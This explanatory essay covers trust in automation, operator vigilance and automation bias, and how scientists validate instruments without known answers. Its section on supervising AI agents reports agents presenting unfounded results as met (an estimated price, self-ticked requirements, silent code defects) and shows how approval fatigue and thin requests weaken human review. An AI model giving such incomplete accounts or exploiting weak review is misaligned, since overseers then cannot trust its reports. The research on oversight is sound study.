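Lee and See describe three grounds for trust. Performance is what the automation does and has done, and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the task. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended.

An operator who can see how much milk reaches the output vat can base her trust on the system's performance, process and purpose. The laboratory's operator loses most of the evidence about performance, because she can see that the furnace heated up but not whether the software named the right compound. She can still judge the process if she can inspect the method and has the expertise to evaluate it. A crystallographer who reads that the A-Lab rewarded its fitting program for a close fit rather than a correct identification has good reason to doubt the results before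 she examines any powder. Purpose is the easiest ground to keep, since it takes only a description, but it is also the weakest, because knowing what the designers intended does not tell her whether they succeeded.

People rely on what they know of a machine's purpose when deciding whether to trust it, at least at first. Muir had expected trust to rest first on the machine's predictability, then on its dependability, and finally on faith that it would cope with new situations. She and Moray found the reverse order. Lee and See attribute this to the operators having read a description of the automation's purpose before they used it.

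That order may not be general. When Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 male students in Japan, dependability was the best predictor of overall trust throughout. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a published version of this work as a failed replication. But a sample of 12 students is too small to settle which ground for trust matters most at each stage. Jieun Lee's experiments also found the broader pattern, in which trust grew with use and could recover from a fault once the machine ran without errors.

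According to Lee and See, trust is more fragile when it has one basis than when it has several. An operator who trusts the laboratory only because its makers described it well has no other reason to keep trusting it after the first serious failure.

### Fluency, consistency, reputation and expectation

When operators cannot see performance, they look for other signs of it. A sign is useful only if it accompanies true reports more often than false ones. Of the 27 reported successes, 19 are true. If 18 of the true reports and seven of the eight false ones came with a tidy plot and a clear explanation, keeping only those 25 would raise the share of true reports from 70% to 72%. A sign that accompanied 15 of the true reports and two of the false ones would raise it to 88%.

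Like tidy plots, polished and easy-to-follow writing is probably a poor guide to whether a report is correct, because software can produce the same clean paragraph for a correct identification and an incorrect one. Yet presentation affects how people judge content. Lee and See cite research in which viewers thought a television set presented as a news specialist had better content than a general one.

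Automation can also remove signs that are cruder than a software display but better evidence, because they come directly from the process. The social scientist Shoshana Zuboff interviewed a boiler operator who used to judge the fire by its colour and the boiler by its sound, and who felt uncomfortable away from them.

Consistency is a better reason to trust a readout, but it is mainly useful for detecting errors. If the same sample receives different names on two runs, at least one is wrong, whereas matching names may only mean that the analysis repeated a mistake. People tend to trust consistent systems anyway. In the experiments that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant error. This made sense in the pasteurisation plant, where an operator who knew that the pump always ran slow could set it higher, though she could not have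 corrected a constant error that she did not know about.

Reputation can substitute for an operator's own experience of a system, provided it rests on someone else's experience. Lee and See describe a study by James Bliss and colleagues in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings. A rumour that false alarms were rarer than they were counteracted the effect, so hearsay outweighed what people had experienced. A laboratory's reputation is therefore only about as reliable as the checks behind it. If ten colleagues trust a system because they all read the same press release, their agreement is little more evidence than the opinion of one.

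In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee note that studies of trust assume it converges over time but typically last only hours or days. They suggest that on long missions, small disturbances could lead a team's trust to quite different end points. If the same is true in laboratories, two technicians could work with the same machine for years and still disagree about whether to trust it.

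An operator's expectations are harder to judge as a basis for trust, because a readout that matches them is more likely to be true. When few syntheses of a given kind work, a reported success is less likely to be true, so the operator is right to be more suspicious of it. But Lee and See point out that a mismatch with expectations can undermine trust even when the automation performs well, and a laboratory that looks for new materials should produce some surprises. An operator who checks only the surprises will also miss false reports that she expected to be true.

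### Why most alarms are false

An alarm is a readout that appears only when the apparatus detects a problem. Serious problems are usually rare, so a low base rate makes alarms less reliable, just as it does reports of success. Suppose the laboratory installs an alarm for furnace faults, which occur in 100 of every 10,000 syntheses. The alarm goes off in 90% of the runs with a fault and 5% of the runs without one. That produces 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 15% of alarms are true. Silence is far more reliable, since only 10 of the 9,415 runs without an alarm have a fault.

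The engineer can make the alarm less sensitive. If it then went off in 1% of sound runs and 70% of faulty ones, there would be 99 false alarms and 70 true ones, so 41% of alarms would be true. However, the alarm would miss 30 faults instead of 10. The better setting depends on how serious a missed fault is and how long it takes to check a furnace.

Joachim Meyer, whose work Lee and See summarise, distinguished two ways of using a warning system. An operator complies when she acts because an alarm has sounded. She relies, in a narrower sense than the one used so far, when she leaves things alone because the system indicates that all is well. False alarms should mainly weaken compliance, because the operator learns that an alarm often means nothing. If the system misses faults, she learns that silence is unsafe, which should mainly weaken reliance. The two effects probably overlap, since an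 operator tired of false alarms may stop looking at the panel altogether. Meyer found that people were more cautious with systems that signal danger than with those that signal normal operation.

Bliss also found that people tend to answer roughly the same share of alarms as they believe to be true. This is usually a poor policy. An operator who answered 15% of the furnace alarms at random would reach about 14 of the 90 real faults. If every alarm looks the same, she should answer all of them if preventing the damage from one fault is worth more than 6.5 inspections, and none otherwise. Answering some of them makes sense only if she can tell which are more likely to be real, for instance from the furnace's temperature record.

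### Abandoning a machine after a visible error

People often hold automation to a higher standard than they hold each other. Lee and See report that those who expect an automated aid to be perfect may stop using it when they find it is not. People were also more likely to reject an automated aid than a human one, even though they said they preferred the automated kind. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. The term comes from experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it forecast better than a person. In later experiments, though, people accepted an imperfect algorithm more readily when they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

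The timing of errors also affects trust. In one study that Lee and See cite, people trusted automation less than its later performance warranted when it began unreliably and then improved. Trust held up better when reliability started high and declined. Estimates of the reliability below which trust collapses range from 60% to 90%, and Lee and See conclude that no single threshold exists. The overnight laboratory's 70% falls inside that range, so its operator might keep using the list or give up on it, depending on when she discovered the errors and what she had expected.

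An operator can react only to the errors she discovers, and these are an unrepresentative sample. A jammed rack gets her attention, while a misidentified compound stays on the list of reported successes unnoticed. She could therefore lose trust in a laboratory with unreliable robots and careful analysis, but keep trusting one with reliable robots and careless analysis. Repairing the rack would raise her trust without making any reported success more likely to be true.

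### Stated confidence

Many systems include a confidence level in their reports, as a number or in words. The wording can influence people for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Lee and See cite research on software that gave advice in different styles. Firm phrases such as "You should definitely do this" appealed to people with dominant personalities, and tentative ones appealed to submissive people. An operator's temperament may therefore partly determine whether she accepts a report such as "this is definitely the target compound."

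The meaning of a number depends on how the software calculates it, however objective it looks. The A-Lab's figure measures how much variants of one neural network agree. Low agreement can show that a pattern is ambiguous to the network, but the figure is much less likely to reveal a mistake that all the variants share. If the simulated patterns used to train them omitted the disordered form of a compound, almost all the variants could agree on the same wrong answer.

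Stated confidence can be useful if the operator compares it with outcomes. Suppose the software reports 27 successes, 20 with 95% confidence and seven with 60%. If those figures were accurate, about 23 of the reports should be true, but only 19 are, so the software is overconfident. Its ranking might still be good. If 17 of the 20 high-confidence reports and two of the other seven were true, the operator would do well to check the seven first. Software that gave every report a confidence of 70% would be right on average but would not help her choose which reports to check.

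## Why people miss faults in a machine they are told to watch

An operator who knows exactly how far to trust her laboratory still has to notice when something goes wrong. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people watch machines for faults. They have found that people do it poorly, especially when the machine usually works.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about factories and aircraft. She starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to replace them. The designer can automate only the tasks he understands well enough to specify, so he leaves the rest to the operators. They must also monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone who can.

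An operator who takes over from an automated system needs manual skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few actions and its output changes smoothly, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings back and forth. An expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice, and may be unable to tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from her own clumsy correction. She also needs more skill than she did when she ran the plant by hand every day, because she now takes over only when it is misbehaving.

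The operator's knowledge of the process fades too, because people learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator summoned by an alarm has no time to do this. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had gained under manual control, which the next generation would lack. Laboratories could have the same problem. A student who has only ever read software's interpretations of diffraction patterns may never learn to spot an odd one, as a chemist who has interpreted hundreds by hand might.

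Bainbridge thought people could not monitor an automated system for faults. She cited experiments by Norman Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

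Even a fully attentive operator cannot check each decision as a computer makes it, because companies install computers to decide faster than a person and weigh more information. She can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, her sense of what looks acceptable is a poor reason to overrule the computer. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

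She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get so little practice in their normal work. These remedies mainly help people who can still take over. In the overnight laboratory, the furnace has cooled before the operator arrives, so the argument about monitoring matters more there.

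### Vigilance and complacency

Mackworth ran his experiments for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. Each participant sat alone for two hours in front of a blank clock face, on which a pointer moved one step every second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer moved two steps at once, and the participant had to press a key. Participants missed about 16% of these double steps in the first half hour and between 26% and 28% in each later half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement.

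Bainbridge's half-hour limit overstates the result, since people still caught almost three quarters of the double steps at the end. But Mackworth's participants had something to detect every two and a half minutes on average, while the operator of a reliable machine may wait months for a fault. Mackworth also found that the decline largely disappeared when he told people, after each double step, whether they had caught it. The laboratory's operator rarely gets this feedback, because nobody tells her which false successes she has accepted.

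Most operators have other work to do while they watch. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people a flight simulation in which they steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. For some participants, the routine always caught the same share of malfunctions, either 14 or 9 out of every 16. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

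After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures on average, compared with about four fifths for those whose routine kept changing in reliability. When people had only the monitoring to do, they caught the failures efficiently under either arrangement, so boredom is an unlikely explanation. People with a steady routine seem to have given their attention to the steering and the fuel instead, which Parasuraman and colleagues called complacency. An operator who has other work to do during the day is in much the same position.

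### Errors of omission and commission

Automation can also change what people do with evidence they can see. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simplified flight simulation. Some also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

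On six occasions, the aid failed to mention an event that the gauges showed. Students with the aid responded to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and the students took it about 65% of the time. Automation bias covers both errors of omission, in which people miss an event because the aid did not mention it, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong recommendation.

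The comparison shows that a fairly reliable aid made people worse at using perfectly reliable gauges. It includes only the events on which the aid failed, so it does not show that the students would have done better overall without the aid.

Experts make these errors too. In an earlier simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, airline pilots missed about 55% of the failures that their automation did not announce. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. Accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from about 82% to 46% among the most experienced. These drops are measured from accuracy with correct suggestions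 rather than from unaided accuracy, so they probably exaggerate the harm.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later tested three remedies. Holding students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced both kinds of error, but holding them accountable for other parts of the job did not. Pairs missed unannounced events and followed wrong advice as often as individuals did. Training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. One likely reason is that a recommendation can remind trained people of the warning, but they get no such reminder when the aid fails to report an event.

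Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this research and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Training did help with one kind of error.

### How often a sensible operator should look

Calling someone complacent implies that she should have been looking, but nobody can look at everything all the time. In the 1960s, John Senders worked out how a person should divide her attention among several instruments. His model uses a result from communications engineering. If a signal never fluctuates faster than *W* cycles per minute, 2*W* evenly spaced samples per minute are enough to reconstruct it. An operator should therefore look at each instrument in proportion to how fast it can change, and the share of her time that an instrument needs is

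share of time = 2 × *W* × *d*

where *d* is the length of one look in minutes. When Senders tested people with several dials, they roughly followed this pattern, although they looked at the slow dials somewhat more often than the model required and at the fast ones somewhat less.

Suppose the laboratory's operator stays for a night and has three readouts to watch, each of which takes three seconds to read:

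| Readout | Fastest fluctuation | Looks needed per hour | Time per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furnace temperature | One cycle every 2 minutes | 60 | 180 seconds |
| Gas pressure | One cycle every 20 minutes | 6 | 18 seconds |
| Cooling-water flow | One cycle every 2 hours | 1 | 3 seconds |

The operator needs only 201 seconds an hour, and about 90% of her looks should go to the furnace. Suppose the cooling water fails for the first time, then recovers after ten minutes. If she checks it once an hour, she has a one in six chance of seeing the fault, so she will probably miss it even if she follows the model perfectly. The model also leaves out the consequences of a missed fault. If ten minutes without cooling would ruin the furnace, she should look more often or install an alarm.

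Neville Moray, who ran the pasteurisation experiments on trust, criticised research on complacency, arguing that a missed fault is not enough to prove it. Someone who monitors a reliable machine sensibly will check it rarely and will therefore miss some faults. To prove complacency, researchers would have to work out how often the person should have checked and then show that she checked less often.

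Parasuraman and Manzey answered the objection with studies that measured attention more directly. In one series, an automated aid diagnosed faults in a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. The researchers knew which readings participants needed to confirm each diagnosis and could count how many they opened. Many people opened too few, but others opened every reading they needed and still accepted a wrong diagnosis, which a theory about how often people look cannot explain.

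The 1993 experiment also gives some reason to doubt that its participants were sampling sensibly. Some of those with constant reliability had an automated routine that missed seven of every 16 malfunctions, and a sensible operator would check such a routine often. Moray's objection is stronger against accident reports, because investigators know that the crew missed a signal but rarely know how often a careful crew would have looked.

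### Faults that leave no visible trace

In all of these experiments, participants could see evidence of the fault, either a jump of the pointer or a malfunction shown on a gauge. To catch a fault by watching, an operator needs evidence of it on the display, has to look while the evidence is there, and has to recognise what it means. The chance of catching the fault is the product of these three probabilities, so it is zero if no evidence reaches the display, however well the operator watches. At Three Mile Island, an operator could not have learned that the valve was open by watching its lamp.

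Bainbridge pointed out that automation can hide a developing fault, because the controller compensates for it and keeps the readings normal until it can no longer do so. If a pump gradually loses power, for example, the flow may stay steady because the controller keeps turning the pump up. For this reason, she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Suppose that two of the laboratory's eight false successes came from mix-ups that a camera would have shown, and six came from wrong identifications that produced the same kind of log entry as correct ones. A night watcher who caught one mix-up would leave 26 reported successes, 19 of them true, and raise the predictive value from 70% to 73%. A perfect watcher would raise it to 76%, and neither a second watcher nor better training could raise it further by watching alone. Finding the other six requires new evidence, such as a different kind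 of measurement of the powder.

### People who supervise AI agents

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how people cope with invisible faults when they supervise AI agents. They had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a defect that the tests did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

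One of these silent defects was in code that added up a customer's charges and ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. Most of them did more than run the tests, but fewer got any further:

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
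|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects by inspecting and editing the code themselves.

The largest group of failures came at an early stage. In 23 tasks, participants did only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. In five others, they had evidence of the defect on the screen and misread it. An observer who saw only that participants were running code and asking questions would have thought the supervision was going well. The participants thought so too, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases where they left a silent defect in place.

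A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks exposed more defects and they interpreted the results better, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain some of this improvement.

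Programming experience also helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This fits Bainbridge's worry about skills, because people caught defects by knowing how to program, and they get less practice when an agent does the programming for them.

A better display might help when the evidence exists but is hard to find. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an agent that answers questions by browsing the web and keeps a record of its steps. In their first study, they asked 12 people to use it to compare an aquarium's annual passes with daily tickets for a family. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. Six times, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three people noticed.

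In a second study, participants judged an agent's finished answers using different summaries. They recognised only 39% of the wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, but 65% when given a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks also differed, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. But a reasonable plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly, just as a sensible recipe is weak evidence of what a synthesis produced.

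Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display around the list and tested it on 12 new participants, who judged 77% of the answers correctly with it and 73% with the ordinary display, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. Participants who spotted a wrong answer did so about 40 seconds faster with the new display. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident in it, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one. The green ticks beside the requirements may partly explain this. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own record, without any independent evidence, so a requirement also received a tick when the agent had wrongly treated it as met.

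### Volume and repeated requests for approval

Careful checking takes time. In the programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Checking a crystal is a different job, but if each check took 10.8 minutes, the operator would need almost five hours to check the 27 reported successes.

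Many AI agents also ask for permission before they act, and people who receive many such requests start to approve them without reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on people's files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to run without asking. Some users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. Because the sample includes only reported problems, it cannot show how often automatic approval does no harm.

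Sending a reviewer more requests can make a system less safe, according to a mathematical model in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026). Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous actions a day. If a filter sends the reviewer five requests, four of them dangerous, she reads them carefully and stops 90% of the dangerous ones, or 3.6 a day on average. If it sends her 500 requests, including all ten dangerous ones, she starts skimming and stops only 20% of the ten, or two a day on average. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how quickly reviewers tire, which researchers would have to measure in people.

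People who approve more actions automatically do not always pay less attention. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they monitored an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, time, and fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes data from the AI company Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been saving their attention for moments that looked suspicious, much as they should under Senders's model, but this works only when a fault produces visible signs.

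Fewer requests would help a tired reviewer, but many requests lack the information she needs. In 31 of the 290 reports about files, the request showed a command but not what it would do. One was a routine-looking request to run a setup script, and approving it allowed any code in the script to run. Even a well-rested reviewer who read the request carefully would not know what she was approving unless she opened the script.

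## Judging an instrument when nobody knows the right answer

An operator who cannot catch false reports by watching can still look for reasons to trust the instrument behind a report. She could test a kitchen scale by weighing an object of known mass. An instrument that measures something for the first time is harder to judge, because nobody knows the correct result. Physicists have often faced this problem, and sociologists and philosophers have disagreed since the 1980s about how physicists solve it.

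### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins described the difficulty in *Changing Order* (1985), a book about how scientists repeat each other's experiments. Feiten, in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a seminar handout, quotes the main passages. Collins called the problem the experimenter's regress, and his argument has five steps:

1. To find out whether a phenomenon exists, scientists need a good detector.
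2. A good detector is one that gives the right result.
3. The right result is "detected" if the phenomenon exists and "not detected" if it does not.
4. Nothing except its results on that phenomenon shows whether a detector is good.
5. So scientists cannot know that they have a good detector until they know whether the phenomenon exists, which is what they built the detector to find out.

The regress causes no trouble when everyone knows what the right result is. Someone who builds a standard type of laser knows that it works when it produces a beam. But if one group detects a new phenomenon and another does not, each can blame the other's equipment. A third experiment may not settle the matter, because someone has to judge whether the third group did it competently.

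The overnight laboratory's operator is in the same position. Good software would correctly identify the 20 syntheses that worked, but she could check this only if she already knew which 20 they were.

### Weber's gravitational waves

Collins built his argument on the work of Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland. Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that accelerating masses give off gravitational waves, which should very slightly stretch and squeeze anything they pass through. Weber hung a large aluminium bar in a vacuum and isolated it from the ground with layers of lead and rubber. A passing wave would make the bar vibrate, and crystals attached to it turned the vibrations into an electrical signal.

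Heat makes the bar vibrate too, so Weber counted only pulses above a threshold. In 1969 he claimed to detect about seven pulses a day from gravitational waves. This was more than 1,000 times the rate physicists expected from events in space, and most of them were sceptical (Franklin, 2004, *Doing Much About Nothing*).

Weber then reported pulses that arrived simultaneously at two detectors 1,000 miles apart. Random noise should rarely produce such coincidences. If each detector produces 100 noise pulses a day, and two pulses count as simultaneous when they fall within half a second of each other, chance would produce about 0.12 coincidences a day (100 × 100 × 1 second / 86,400 seconds). An experimenter can also measure the chance rate by shifting one detector's record in time, which separates any real pairs and leaves only accidental ones. Weber found more coincidences without the shift than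 with it.

These results were credible enough for other physicists to build detectors. Six experiments looked for the waves and found none. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, lists several faults that critics found in Weber's work. Weber admitted that an error in his computer program had created false coincidences. He had also reported coincidences between two detectors whose data turned out to have been recorded four hours apart. A gravitational wave crosses the Earth in a fraction of a second, so his method had found a signal where there could not have been one.

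Critics also suspected that Weber had adjusted his threshold to get the largest effect, and a computer simulation showed that this could produce a signal from noise. Weber denied doing this, and in 1976 he published data in which the excess of coincidences appeared at a range of thresholds. By then few physicists were interested, and nobody tried to answer the new evidence. Franklin counted 14 citations of the 1976 paper, three by Weber himself, compared with 149 for one of Weber's 1970 papers.

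Most physicists had rejected Weber's claim by 1975, though he defended it until he died in 2000. Collins thought that no single negative result had been decisive. In his account, opinion turned against the claim when a physicist he calls Q attacked it forcefully in print. A member of Q's group told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting no detection "would have just sunk without trace". The LIGO observatories first detected gravitational waves in 2015, using instruments far more sensitive than Weber's. LIGO's scientists also test their analysis with hidden artificial signals.

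### Franklin's strategies for believing a result

Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of physics, rejects the fourth step of the regress. Scientists can judge a detector by how it performs on things other than the disputed phenomenon, and by much else besides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) sets out his strategies, together with two from the philosopher Ian Hacking, intervention and confirmation by different apparatus:

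| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Calibration on a known signal | A new spectrometer reproduces the known spectrum of hydrogen |
| Reproducing an expected distortion | A sample mixed with oil shows the oil's spectrum as well as its own |
| Intervention with a predicted effect | A biologist injects fluid into a cell and sees the cell change shape under the microscope |
| Elimination of known errors | Astronomers rule out lightning, dust and faulty transmission before claiming electric discharges in Saturn's rings |
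| Confirmation by different apparatus | Several kinds of microscope show the same dots in a cell |
| A well-supported theory of the instrument | The physics of electrons explains how an electron microscope forms an image |
| A well-supported theory of the phenomenon | Two experiments find a new particle with nearly the mass that theory predicted |
| A pattern too orderly to be a fault | The spots of light that Galileo saw near Jupiter move as moons would |
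| A statistical argument | A peak in a graph is too large to be a likely product of chance |

The statistical argument needs care when scientists look in many places. In the 1960s, particle physicists searched graphs for peaks that could be new particles, and accepted a peak if it rose three standard deviations above the background. Chance produces a deviation that large at any one point only 0.27% of the time. But they plotted so many graphs that some chance peaks were almost certain. On average, 1,000 independent points would produce about 2.7 such deviations. Physicists later required four standard deviations, which reduces the expected number to about 0.06.

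Franklin argues that the strategies together gave physicists good reason to believe Weber's critics. The critics had exchanged data and programs, looked for errors in their own methods and calibrated their detectors, while Weber's work contained known mistakes. Franklin does not claim that any strategy, or any fixed combination of them, guarantees a correct result.

### Whether calibration settled the dispute

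The critics calibrated their detectors by sending small pulses of known energy into the bars, and the detectors registered the pulses. The critics eventually persuaded Weber to try the same test, and he admitted that his detector was 20 times less efficient at finding the pulses than theirs.

The difference came from the analysis. Weber's program looked for changes in the size of the bar's vibration, while his critics' program also used changes in its phase, the point a vibration has reached in its cycle. A pulse that hits a bar already in motion may change the phase more than the size. Weber accepted that the critics' program was better at finding short pulses, but he argued that real gravitational waves came in longer pulses, which his program found more easily. He was therefore using his disputed detections as evidence that the test pulses were the wrong kind.

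Collins argued that calibration always assumes "near identity" between the effects of the substitute signal and the unknown one. This assumption usually needs no mention, but the critics had applied an electrical pulse to one end of the bar, whereas a gravitational wave would act on all of it. One researcher raised this objection and tried to calibrate his detector with the changing gravitational pull of a small rotating bar instead. In *Paper 3*, a page on his website, Collins adds that Weber could have rejected that test as well, because the pull of a nearby moving mass is not the same as a wave from space. Weber could therefore have held out longer by rejecting calibration. Collins concluded that calibration helped to close the debate only because scientists had agreed to limit the interpretations they would consider.

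Franklin replies that "a force is a force", whatever produces it. He also writes that nobody questioned the test pulses at the time, which conflicts with Collins's report of the researcher who did. His better argument is that the critics ran Weber's preferred program on their own data and still found no waves. Ronald Drever, one of the critics, looked for longer pulses and found none either. Waves that made Weber's bar vibrate should also have made similar bars vibrate, whether or not the waves resembled the test pulses.

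That still leaves some room for doubt because the bars and their electronics differed. Drever said in 1974 that each negative experiment had a different loophole, so together the experiments closed most of the loopholes. He thought it had become difficult, though not impossible, to reconcile all the results with Weber's claim. One group later published another negative result from an experiment it had made as similar to Weber's as possible.

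Collins and Franklin disagree less than this exchange suggests. Collins says he never argued that Weber's critics were irrational or that scientists cannot replicate experiments. The question is why physicists firmly rejected Weber's results when the evidence against them was strong but incomplete. Collins found in interviews that physicists had judged each other partly by reputation, personality, university and even nationality. He inferred that no scientific criteria could settle the matter. Feiten points out that this does not follow, because people may use poor criteria even when good ones are available. Franklin has the better case about Weber's results, but Collins is right that a calibration is informative only to the extent that the test signal resembles the real one.

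Physicists have sometimes dealt with the resemblance problem by choosing a substitute that is harder to detect than the real signal. In 1985 John Simpson reported evidence of an unexpectedly heavy neutrino. Such a neutrino would produce a small kink in the energy spectrum of electrons emitted by certain radioactive materials. Several groups found no kink, but it was unclear whether their instruments could have detected one. A group at Caltech covered part of its detector with aluminium foil to create an artificial kink, and the detector registered it. But the foil should have imitated a neutrino that appeared in 1% of decays, and the result looked more like 2.5%, which left doubt about whether the detector could register the smaller kink.

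A group at Argonne National Laboratory did better by adding a little radioactive carbon to its radioactive sulphur. The carbon produced 1.34% of the decays by direct measurement, and the group's analysis of the electron energies gave 1.4% ± 0.1%. The carbon distorted the energies more smoothly than a heavy neutrino would, which made it harder to detect. An instrument that could detect the carbon should therefore have detected a heavy neutrino, and the group saw no sign of one.

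### Agreement between different microscopes

In *Microscopes*, the philosopher Ian Hacking describes scientists who trusted what they saw without knowing what it was. Under an electron microscope, blood platelets show small dots called dense bodies, which might have been part of the cell or something the microscope had created. Researchers fixed slices of platelets to a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square so they could find the same spot again. They photographed the slices with the electron microscope, then stained them and saw the same dots in the same places with a fluorescence microscope.

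One microscope passes electrons through the specimen, and the other collects light that the stained specimen gives off. Hacking argues that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if such different processes repeatedly created the same false pattern. His teacher, Richard Skaer, had expected to prove the dots were not real, but changed his mind within five minutes of seeing the pictures. His change of mind is some evidence against the idea that scientists simply accept results that fit their commitments.

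The grid also gives a known signal, because its makers first draw it and its letters in ink at a large size. They then shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result. Every kind of microscope shows the letters they drew, at the same tiny scale as the unknown structures.

Hacking concludes that people need theory to build a microscope but not to use one. Biologists learn to recognise false images through practice, by cutting, staining and injecting specimens and seeing what changes. They kept trusting much of what they saw after Ernst Abbe showed in 1873 that people had misunderstood how microscopes form images. But practice had not always been enough, as scientists were still debating in the 1860s whether small globules seen under the microscope were real. The globules turned out to be artefacts of the instrument.

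His argument from coincidence also requires someone to know that the two microscopes are different. A biologist can learn this from a physicist without understanding the details. If she were wrong about this and the microscopes shared a flaw, their agreement could mislead her.

### Thermometers without a standard of temperature

Early makers of thermometers had no trusted instrument to check their own against. *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, explains how scientists came to measure temperature anyway. They first needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. According to the notes, the physician Sanctorius used snow and a candle flame around 1600, and other makers later used the most severe cold of winter. But confirming that an event always happens at the same temperature seems to require a thermometer.

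Even after scientists had agreed on melting ice as 0°C and boiling water as 100°C, thermometers disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, one filled with alcohol read 44°C and one filled with water read 26°C. Chang calls the underlying difficulty the problem of nomic measurement. Scientists infer a quantity *X*, such as temperature, from something they can observe, *Y*, such as the volume of a liquid. To do so they need a law,

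*X* = *f*(*Y*)

but they cannot test the law by experiment without already knowing the values of *X*.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to obtain known temperatures by mixing hot and cold water. In a mixture that he calculated to be at 40°C, a mercury thermometer read 38.6°C, an alcohol one 33.7°C and a water one 19.2°C, so he favoured mercury. But his calculation assumed that each degree of warming takes water the same amount of heat, and his calibration was no more certain than that assumption. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the true temperatures of such mixtures were higher than De Luc's, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were lower.

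In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault avoided these theories by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. He assumed that a body has one temperature at a time, so two thermometers that disagree cannot both be right. Mercury thermometers failed his test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354°C and one made of crystal read 360.5°C. Air thermometers filled at different densities agreed to within 0.3°C up to about 340°C. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100°C.

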